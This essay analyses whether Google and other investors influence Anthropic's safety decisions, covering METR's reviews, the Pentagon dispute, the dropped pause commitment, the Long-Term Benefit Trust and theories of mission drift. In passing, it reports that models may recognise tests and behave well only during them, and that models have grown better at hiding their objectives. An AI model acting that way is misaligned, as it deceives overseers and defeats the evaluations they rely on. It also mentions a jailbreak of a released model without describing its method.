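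Anthropic has given METR greater access to its information but still keeps some of it from the public. METR's November 5 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

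Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and Google is one of those developers. The explanation is believable, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to the Gemini team, and spreading them could make the race between companies faster and more dangerous. But removing them means the public has to take more on trust. Anthropic can also redact a risk report to honour its contracts with other companies, so if a safety problem involved Google's data centres, a confidentiality clause might keep it out of the public version.

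Outside reviewers can change what Anthropic publishes, but they can't stop a release. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

The policy's conflict-of-interest rules keep Google from acting as a reviewer because they exclude any organisation with a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who conduct a review, and those who supervise them, must also have no such interest. These rules could also affect METR, which Benton joined in August after leaving Anthropic's safety team. A former employee who still owned Anthropic shares couldn't take part in a full review of the company.

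### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

Anthropic's own description of the trust gives some support to Mowshowitz's criticism that it isn't an AI safety body. In 2023, Anthropic said the five trustees had expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". None of the current trustees has a career background in AI safety.

Anthropic says it chooses people from other fields because AI will affect much more than the companies that build it. When Tino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic stressed that his background in law, governance and international affairs would be useful as governments and institutions adopted AI. Daniela Amodei gave a similar reason for Ben Bernanke's appointment in 2026, saying she expected his judgement to help Anthropic anticipate how AI would affect workers and economies.

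Such backgrounds were a better fit before the trust gained its review powers in April. The trustees now have to decide who is qualified to review a risk report and when to ask for a review. They can also declare that a report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge, and they may one day have to vote on a marginal-risk argument. These decisions require some technical judgement. For example, Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is in a test might behave well only during the test. A trustee would have to judge whether this is a minor caveat or undermines much of the evidence.

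The trustees can get help from reviewers such as METR, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, is used to weighing uncertain measurements. But a trustee has to notice that a claim looks doubtful before asking for a review of it. An AI safety researcher could fill the trust's empty fifth seat. Suitable candidates may be scarce, because trustees can't own shares in Anthropic and many people with the right experience have worked at AI companies and been paid partly in shares.

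## Have investors changed any of Anthropic's safety decisions?

No public evidence shows that Google has changed a safety decision at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon even though refusing put its investors' money at risk. Eight weeks later, Google promised it up to $40 billion. Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause dangerous work in February, but it attributed that decision to competition, and Google is one of its competitors. Amazon is the investor with the clearest effect on a Claude model, having told the US government about a security flaw in June.

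### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In late 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), it was pressing four leading AI companies for similar terms.

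Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what happened next as undisputed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department or anyone affiliated with it. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

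Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company.

Google had reasons to want Anthropic to settle with the Pentagon. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). But investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Google probably owned about 12% of it. If the dispute had lowered that valuation by only 1%, Google would have lost about $450 million on paper. Google is also a defence contractor, and on the widest reading of Hegseth's order, it would have had to choose between its Pentagon work and its business with Anthropic, including supplying chips.

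As a competitor, though, Google stood to gain. It wanted the Pentagon to use Gemini, and Anthropic's refusal removed a rival.

Before Anthropic refused, it knew that Hegseth's threat extended to the department's affiliates, which include Anthropic's main computing suppliers. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will take a large financial risk to keep a safety restriction. It is weaker evidence of whether they would defy Google, because nobody has reported that Google asked them to give in.

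### What investors did

Some investors tried to calm Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, but it named no one from Google. Other investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Pentagon contractors using Claude.

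The investors disagreed about what Anthropic should do. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials when he should have built good relationships with them. Others thought he couldn't give in without losing the support of employees and customers who admired his position. Mathews found the same division among six investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

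Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Other large investors stayed silent in public, but one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had requested this, so their silence isn't a reliable sign of what they thought.

Google's public conduct was mildly helpful to Anthropic. On March 6 a Google spokesperson said that Claude would remain available through Google Cloud for work unrelated to defence (The Hill, *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026). Some Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though only in a personal capacity. Google could have punished the refusal by withholding new money that spring, but it made its largest commitment yet.

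Amodei kept both restrictions, so whatever investors told him in private didn't change the decision. Investors may have affected how he pursued it. Anthropic kept negotiating after the ban, and the Defense Department wrote at one point that the two sides were "very close". Investors wanted those talks, but Anthropic also wanted them to protect its own business.

### Google accepted terms that Anthropic refused

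By mid-April Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). Google confirmed the deal on April 28, four days after Anthropic announced Google's investment. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes some of the deal's terms, citing a report by The Information, and Tom's Hardware describes others.

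| Subject | Anthropic's position | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, apart from the two exceptions | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | A contractual ban | The system "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Stopping a particular use | Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude or block a use technically | Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions |
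| Safety settings | Anthropic sets them through training and contract terms | Google must help change them if the government asks |

Google told Axios that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that Google's contract with the Pentagon relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Next Web reported that more than 580 Google employees had urged the company to refuse such a deal. In February, however, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million military contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

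Google and Anthropic therefore gave different answers to much the same demand, which would be surprising if Google set Anthropic's policy on military use. The comparison would be more convincing if Google had lost business because of Anthropic's answer, but Google may have gained some.

### What the courts decided

The government used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic temporarily in March, then on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the government had discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which didn't suggest a real fear of sabotage.

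The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on September 25, under a broader law from 2018. The judges voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that Anthropic could limit what the military can do with Claude because it shapes each new version through training. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

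Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing limits in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the government's terms and being called a security threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. For now, an AI company that keeps a safety limit the Pentagon dislikes risks exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is a heavier penalty than anything Google is known to have threatened.

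### When Amazon reported a flaw

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Jassy also mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

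*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The department then barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic treated the order as an effective ban and took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the dispute lasted until June 30.

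This is the clearest documented case of an investor affecting the availability of a Claude model. Amazon's action led to more caution, whereas the usual worry is that investors will push for less, and a long ban would have hurt Amazon as a shareholder and reseller. Amazon had no vote, but its researchers could test the model and its chief executive could talk to the government.

Jassy's motives aren't clear. He told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, and he may not have expected the government to act as it did. Anthropic changed its decision about the release because the government forced it to, not because an investor asked.

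Google could probably do something similar, since it also sells Claude and has some of the world's best security researchers. A ban on Claude would cost Google money as a shareholder but help Gemini. The public would want Google's researchers to report a serious flaw, but they could also exaggerate a minor one, and officials with little time might struggle to tell the difference.

### The promise to pause

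Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic instead published safety goals it called ambitious but nonbinding, promised regular risk reports, and agreed to outside review in certain cases. Anthropic also turned some of its former safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

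Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still gives this reason for not promising to pause.

A pause, like any delay to a Claude model, would have cost Google money as a shareholder and supplier but helped its competing model, Gemini.

The revision came two months before Anthropic announced Google's $40 billion commitment, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a deal it had already signed. The two could still be connected. Alphabet's accounts listed the commitment as of March 31, five weeks after the revision, so the companies may have been negotiating in February. Anthropic also raised $30 billion from investors that month. An investor about to commit billions would naturally ask what might make the company stop selling new models.

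No one has publicly reported that an investor asked for the change. Anthropic's explanation is also plausible without investor pressure, because Google, OpenAI and others were releasing powerful models every few months and none had promised to wait for Anthropic. But Kaplan's statement can't settle the matter, since a company is unlikely to admit that it weakened a safety policy to please investors.

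Later revisions to the policy don't clearly trend toward what investors would want. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of risk reports, which could make a release harder to defend. In July, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which faster AI research would count as crossing a danger threshold. The April change would be odd if Google's money were steadily weakening the policy.

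Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Within three days, it had dropped its pause promise, which might have cost it billions, and refused to drop its military restrictions, which might cost it as much. Its investors were the same in both cases. One difference is that keeping the pause promise could have put Anthropic behind its rivals permanently, whereas it could keep the military restrictions and still build models as fast as anyone.

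### Disagreements over AI laws

Anthropic and Google have taken different sides on several AI bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and could have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law on safety disclosures. Trade groups supported by Google had opposed that law.

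Google and Anthropic disagreed in 2025 over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. Google had asked the White House for a national approach that would override them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

These cases are a more direct test of Anthropic's independence from Google than the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic supported rules that would have bound Google too. Google had already invested more than $2 billion in Anthropic before the SB 1047 letter. But the laws would have cost Google little compared with its profits, so it may not have cared about Anthropic's position. SB 53 also required little change from Anthropic, which already published safety policies of the kind the law requires.

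Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 before supporting it. Critics could cite this as a sign of Google's influence, since Google would also have liked a weaker bill. But Anthropic would have had to obey the law itself, which is enough to explain the request.

*Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic stood apart from the rest of the industry in nearly every AI policy fight. The main exception involving Google is the antitrust case over Google's search business, in which Anthropic argued against making Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic was defending its funding, and its position had nothing to do with model safety.

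### Working with Google on safety

Anthropic and Google also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, with Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. Their joint work includes a proposed framework for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale could help in a case like Fable's, where officials had to decide within a day whether a flaw justified taking a model away from its users.

When Anthropic and Google cooperate on safety, Google's interest and the public's mostly coincide, so cooperation isn't evidence that Google has influenced Anthropic improperly. But it makes improper influence harder to recognise. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, because publishing sooner would help attackers. Waiting 90 days would therefore be good practice, but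 waiting a year, or publishing a vague version that left out Gemini, might be a favour to Google. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic hadn't published anything couldn't tell whether it was following good practice or protecting Google.

Scoring jailbreaks raises a similar problem, because companies that help write the scale have a reason to give low scores to the flaws they find hardest to fix. Anthropic and Google both have this incentive, so Anthropic would need no pressure from Google to act on it.

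### What Anthropic told its new investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it doesn't exist only to make them money. The cover sets out the duties its directors have because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment.

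The risk section runs to about 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

These warnings give managers some protection from investors, because a shareholder who bought in November can't easily claim surprise if Anthropic later gives up revenue for its mission. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to doing so.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and found that it treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company, but according to Mowshowitz it won't unilaterally slow the development of advanced AI. It had taken a similar position in June. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's global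 peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz also notes Anthropic's statement that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, instead complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because the law requires a prospectus to cover what might hurt investors. The risk of a chemical attack using Claude would belong in it because an attack could lead to lawsuits and lost sales, even if most of the harm fell on people who owned no shares.

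If investors influenced the tone, they were probably the public investors Anthropic was trying to attract rather than Google, which already knew the company well and had promised its money months earlier. Anthropic's refusal to slow down on its own also predates the prospectus, since in February it had given the same argument for changing its scaling policy.

### Would the pressure remain if Google sold its shares?

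Anthropic would have faced some of the same pressure even if Google had sold its whole stake in January 2026. The Pentagon would still have demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so he had bargaining power as a customer with alternatives, in addition to his government powers. Amazon's researchers would still have found the flaw in Fable.

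Anthropic would also have had the same reason to drop its promise to pause if Google had not invested, since Google would still have been developing Gemini. According to *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic hopes to make its rivals safer by setting an example, but to have that influence it must keep up with them in building a technology it considers dangerous. *The State of AI* reports that Coxon, a departing employee, told The Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

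Other investors would have wanted revenue too. A pension fund that held Google's stake in Anthropic would lose as much from a delayed model as Google does, but it would have no competing product like Gemini to benefit from the delay. In that respect, an ordinary investor could press more consistently for quick releases.

Without its stake, Google would lose some ways to pressure Anthropic, such as withholding its remaining investment. But that pressure isn't needed to explain any of the documented decisions. Showing influence specific to Google would require a case where Google wanted something that Anthropic's other investors, customers and rivals didn't, such as Anthropic keeping quiet about a weakness in Gemini. No such case is public.

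### How much does the lack of evidence prove?

Some kinds of influence are much easier to discover than others, and a lack of evidence counts for more in those cases. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Google pressed Anthropic to settle with the Pentagon. Reporters were interviewing many investors about that dispute, so they might have had a 50% chance of discovering such pressure if it occurred. If they found nothing, the estimate should fall to about 11%.

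If the worry is instead that a manager at Anthropic dropped a plan because a Google executive showed disapproval, reporters might have a 5% chance of finding out. Hearing nothing would then lower the same 20% estimate only to about 19%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a lack of press reports can make a loud campaign by Google unlikely while providing almost no evidence about quiet influence.

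Investors also have good reasons to keep their contacts with Anthropic confidential. Most of the people who spoke to Reuters and Albergotti in March did so anonymously, and at least one investor said Anthropic wanted silence. Google has more reason than most to be discreet, because antitrust authorities would be interested in a record of it pressuring a competitor.

If Anthropic's managers drop a safety measure because they expect investors to object, there is no contact with investors to report. The public record is also more likely to include cases in which Anthropic stood firm. Its leaders had good reason to publicise their refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but they would have had little reason to announce that they had abandoned a safety measure.

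Internal documents would be better evidence. Amodei's emails with the Pentagon became public at the end of June only because Anthropic had sued, and they showed months of detailed argument over the two restrictions. The internal documents the CMA read in 2024 predate both the Pentagon dispute and the new scaling policy.

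## Should a safety-focused lab depend on big-tech capital?

Anthropic probably couldn't have caught up with the leading AI companies without money and chips from big technology firms. It now needs Google's chips much more than its money. Whether this reliance is worth accepting depends partly on the factual question of how much a careful company at the frontier can change what its rivals do, and partly on how much danger it may acceptably create for other people while it tries.

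### Microsoft and OpenAI's board

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a non-profit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it apparently as credit for Microsoft's own cloud, and it helped reverse the decision within days. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, Microsoft promised every OpenAI employee a job and played a central part in the negotiations over Altman's return.

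Microsoft's offer was powerful because nearly all the staff were already threatening to leave, which would have left the board governing an almost empty company. People who resign in protest usually have to find separate jobs, and in this field they also lose access to the chips and models they work with. Microsoft could hire them all and give them plenty of computing power and, through its licence to OpenAI's technology, much of what they had already built.

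OpenAI's staff also had money at stake. Outside investors who had planned to buy some of their shares began to pull out after the board dismissed Altman. After he returned, a share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's.

Something similar could happen at Anthropic. Suppose the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei for insisting on the release of a dangerous model, and Google offered to hire everyone who resigned. Anthropic's staff own valuable shares too, and Google has the chips they would need. But no public report mentions a licence that would let them keep developing Claude at Google, so they would have to join the team that builds Claude's competitor. Amodei would also remain a director as long as the founders kept electing him, which would give him a reason to stay and fight the dismissal.

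Google's interests would differ from Microsoft's. In 2023 Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its products and badly needed the company to survive. Google has its own Gemini models, so while it would want to protect its Anthropic shares, it might also be content to hire a few dozen of the best researchers and let the dispute continue.

OpenAI has since given its overseers more power. Stokel-Walker reports that a committee of the non-profit can now halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, whose trustees have no such general power. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, doubts that the people overseeing OpenAI are fully detached, because many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on that board.

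### Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders, like Anthropic's, thought that advanced AI could be dangerous, and they didn't want a single corporation to control it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure, possibly one that non-profit groups use, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

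DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google owned the company, paid for its research and supplied its computers. Its managers could have resigned, but they would have had to leave behind what they had built.

Anthropic set up its trust while Google held only a small, non-voting stake, so it never had to ask Google for independence. Anthropic also has its own customers and revenue. It resembles DeepMind mainly in needing Google's computers, though it has other suppliers too.

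DeepMind's researchers have published a good deal of safety research under Google's ownership, so a lab can do such work without being independent. Their position is weaker when they disagree with Google about a product. If Google's managers overruled them on a Gemini release, they would have no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to turn to.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | DeepMind, 2014–2021 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
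|---|---|---|---|
| Main big-tech backers | Microsoft, with no board seat | Google, which owned the company | Amazon and Google, generally without votes |
| Protection for the mission | A non-profit board | Managers sought a separate legal structure and didn't get it | A trust that elects four of seven directors |
| Source of computing | Microsoft | Google | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others |
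| Result | Altman returned and most of the directors left | Google ended the talks | No comparable conflict so far |

### The case for taking the money

Anthropic argues that it should stay at the frontier because some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and people need access to such models to study and reduce those dangers. A leading company can also set standards that others copy. Training leading models costs billions of dollars, and few investors could supply that much in Anthropic's early years.

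There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. Gadinis (2026) credits Anthropic with publishing the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and notes that two competing labs adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's founders also told investors that they had held back their most capable model until its safeguards were good enough, giving up revenue and ground to competitors. A company without such a capable model couldn't have set that example.

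Some safety work also has to happen inside a company that trains models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He could have written about a model's character anywhere, but he needed a developer in order to try his ideas on a model that millions of people use.

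The best reply is that Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race. Every improvement in Claude gives Google and OpenAI a reason to move faster. The framework that rivals copied in 2023 was voluntary, and Anthropic has since removed the promise to pause from its own. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available choice and still not be good enough. On that view, Anthropic's approach looks promising if careful engineering can solve the safety problem, but if the problem is much harder than that, adding one more careful competitor won't protect anyone.

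Even if safety work needs frontier models, it may no longer need big-tech money. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion. Google and Amazon had supplied roughly $42 billion of the money raised. If Anthropic had raised the rest without them, it would still have had about $90 billion.

In early 2023 investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion, so a few hundred million dollars from Google made a big difference. Later investors paid for a company that this early money had helped to build. Suppliers also look at a customer's cash before they promise it years of computing, so money can be useful to Anthropic even while unspent. Still, Anthropic could almost certainly decline another $10 billion from Google today if the terms were unwelcome.

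### Can a company be independent of investors and dependent on suppliers?

Anthropic could buy back every share Google owns and still need Google's chips. Critics of concentrated cloud power therefore think rules about votes and directors don't address the main problem.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers who also own a valuable stake "superstakeholders". A superstakeholder who dislikes a decision can withdraw something the company can't work without, whereas an ordinary shareholder can only complain or sell. Before the 2023 crisis, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

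Owning shares also changes a supplier's incentives. A supplier with no stake in a customer prefers that the customer stay steady and pay for years, but one with a large stake may gain more from a gamble that could triple the customer's value, even if it could also ruin the customer. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth many times what Anthropic must pay it each year, so Google's interest as an owner could easily outweigh its interest in keeping a reliable customer.

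The chapter also cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley, who describe a pattern in which big technology companies support start-ups, then stifle competition from them, and eventually buy the ones that threaten their business. Weiss (2026) is also sceptical, arguing that when AI start-ups give outsiders a say in order to protect a mission, those outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors. OpenAI's directors, for example, had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't replace the staff or the computers.

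The best reply is that Google can't easily use a power this destructive, because it would hurt itself too. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demands, so dependence on suppliers hasn't made its leaders timid in every case. The argument about suppliers is more persuasive when the stakes are small, as with a research paper that might annoy Google.

### Drift without an order

A company can also lose its mission gradually, without any investor asking it to. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" and explained it with takeovers. Suppose shares in a careful company trade at $100. A bidder offers $110 because it plans to drop the company's expensive safety tests and expects the shares to be worth $120 afterwards. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling, and a holding that small will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. Many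 shareholders who would rather keep the tests therefore sell. Directors anticipate this, so they cut the tests themselves to raise the share price and keep bidders away.

Hart and Zingales thought directors might drift even without a bidder, because they believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

Neither mechanism fits Anthropic well. Nobody can take control by buying its public shares while the founders and the trust hold their special shares. Its directors also have a different legal duty. Gadinis cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 ruling in which a Delaware court confirmed that duty.

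*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift despite their safeguards against shareholders, because they gave large stakes to employees and suppliers. These groups can influence decisions without a takeover because they take part in the work every day.

For example, suppose Anthropic's managers shorten safety tests by 5% with each release to keep pace with a rival. Each cut looks harmless, and the staff have little reason to object because their shares rise with every successful launch. After ten releases, the tests take about 60% as long as they used to, though nobody proposed a cut that large.

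The chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI is partly speculation. An outside review later blamed Altman's dismissal on a breakdown in trust, so his return doesn't prove that profit defeated safety. The theory is also hard to test, because a weaker safety policy counts as drift, but a company that resists pressure may just not have drifted yet. A fair test would track particular commitments over several years, including those Anthropic has strengthened, and look at what its managers wrote when they changed them.

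Gadinis argues instead that Anthropic's business rewards caution. Banks, insurers and drug companies buy Claude because they expect it to behave predictably. A company funded by advertising needs people to keep chatting, and a less restrained chatbot may hold their attention longer. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. This removes one reason to become less cautious, but business customers mostly reward protection against harms that would affect them.

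### Could the money reward caution?

If shares make people less careful, a company could tie the number of shares they receive to safety, an option the Harvard chapter considers. For example, an Anthropic researcher who expects 1,000 shares after three years might get 1,200 if the company met its safety goals and 600 if it had a serious accident.

Someone would have to measure safety, and the people who choose the measure would control their colleagues' pay. Research cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always meet the goals for similar environmental and social bonuses, which suggests that companies set easy targets. The worst harms might also appear long after the three years ended. Anthropic's trustees own no shares and receive pay only for their time (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*), so they would be reasonable judges, but they would still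 need technical help to tell a hard target from an easy one.

Investors' money could carry similar conditions. Legal scholars have proposed a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. The new shares would shrink existing owners' stakes, so those owners would have a reason to defend the mission. Another proposal is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals.

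Google's last $10 billion depends on revenue targets and other milestones. Google could instead have lent the money at low interest, with a right to convert the loan into shares if Anthropic released a model without completing certain tests. That would have discouraged Anthropic from rushing releases. But a lender who accepts low interest gives up money for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders. Anthropic could now look for them among the public, which a private start-up can't easily do.

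### Do rival backers restrain each other?

Anthropic has long answered worries about Google by pointing to its other partners. It says Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

Rival backers protect Anthropic when they want different things, but much less when they agree. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's financial investors and most of its staff all wanted him back, so having several groups involved added to the pressure on the board.

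Each new supplier contract makes Anthropic less dependent on Google but adds to the minimum payments that Anthropic has to cover with sales. The company partly exchanges pressure from one supplier for a general need to keep revenue growing. That is probably a good exchange for someone worried about Google in particular, but it does much less for someone worried about Anthropic moving too fast.

### How far should guardians be able to overrule investors?

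John Morley of Yale Law School and two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, advised Anthropic on the trust, so they weren't neutral. But they claimed less for it than some of its admirers do. On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they presented it as a modest experiment and an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". The trust makes a small change to how Anthropic chooses directors, and it can't be expected to solve a shortage of chips.

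Fried and Reiter (2026) object in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Anthropic raises billions from people who want a profit and then lets a self-appointed group decide how much of that profit to give up. They found only one earlier case of such a group outside OpenAI and Anthropic, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and concluded that the group there had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of its mission.

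Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and let an independent board look after the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The board could take a position, but Unilever owned the business, and the next year it sold the Israeli operation to a local licensee, so the ice cream stayed on sale.

Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects most of the parent company's board and no larger company owns Anthropic. One old case about ice cream is also weak evidence about AI. But Fried and Reiter identify a real difficulty, which is that investors who expect guardians to waste their money will ask for a way to remove them. They think this may explain why Anthropic gave a large majority of investors a "kill switch" over the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the opposite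 concern, that investors could use this power too easily. The founders and employees now seem to hold much of that power.

Studies of European companies owned by charitable foundations are more encouraging. The Harvard chapter reports that these companies tend to be fairly profitable, and that they keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the managers. They also do well when those directors feel like owners, which the chapter calls unlikely for trustees with one-year terms. But Neil Shah has been a trustee since 2023, so renewals can give a trustee time to feel like an owner.

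Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, doubts that any such arrangement can be enough. He argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that good corporate governance could help for a while, but that governments should soon take charge of AI safety, much as they control nuclear material and dangerous germs. In November 2026, after Anthropic filed its prospectus, he discussed the trust, the share classes, and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit on the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026).

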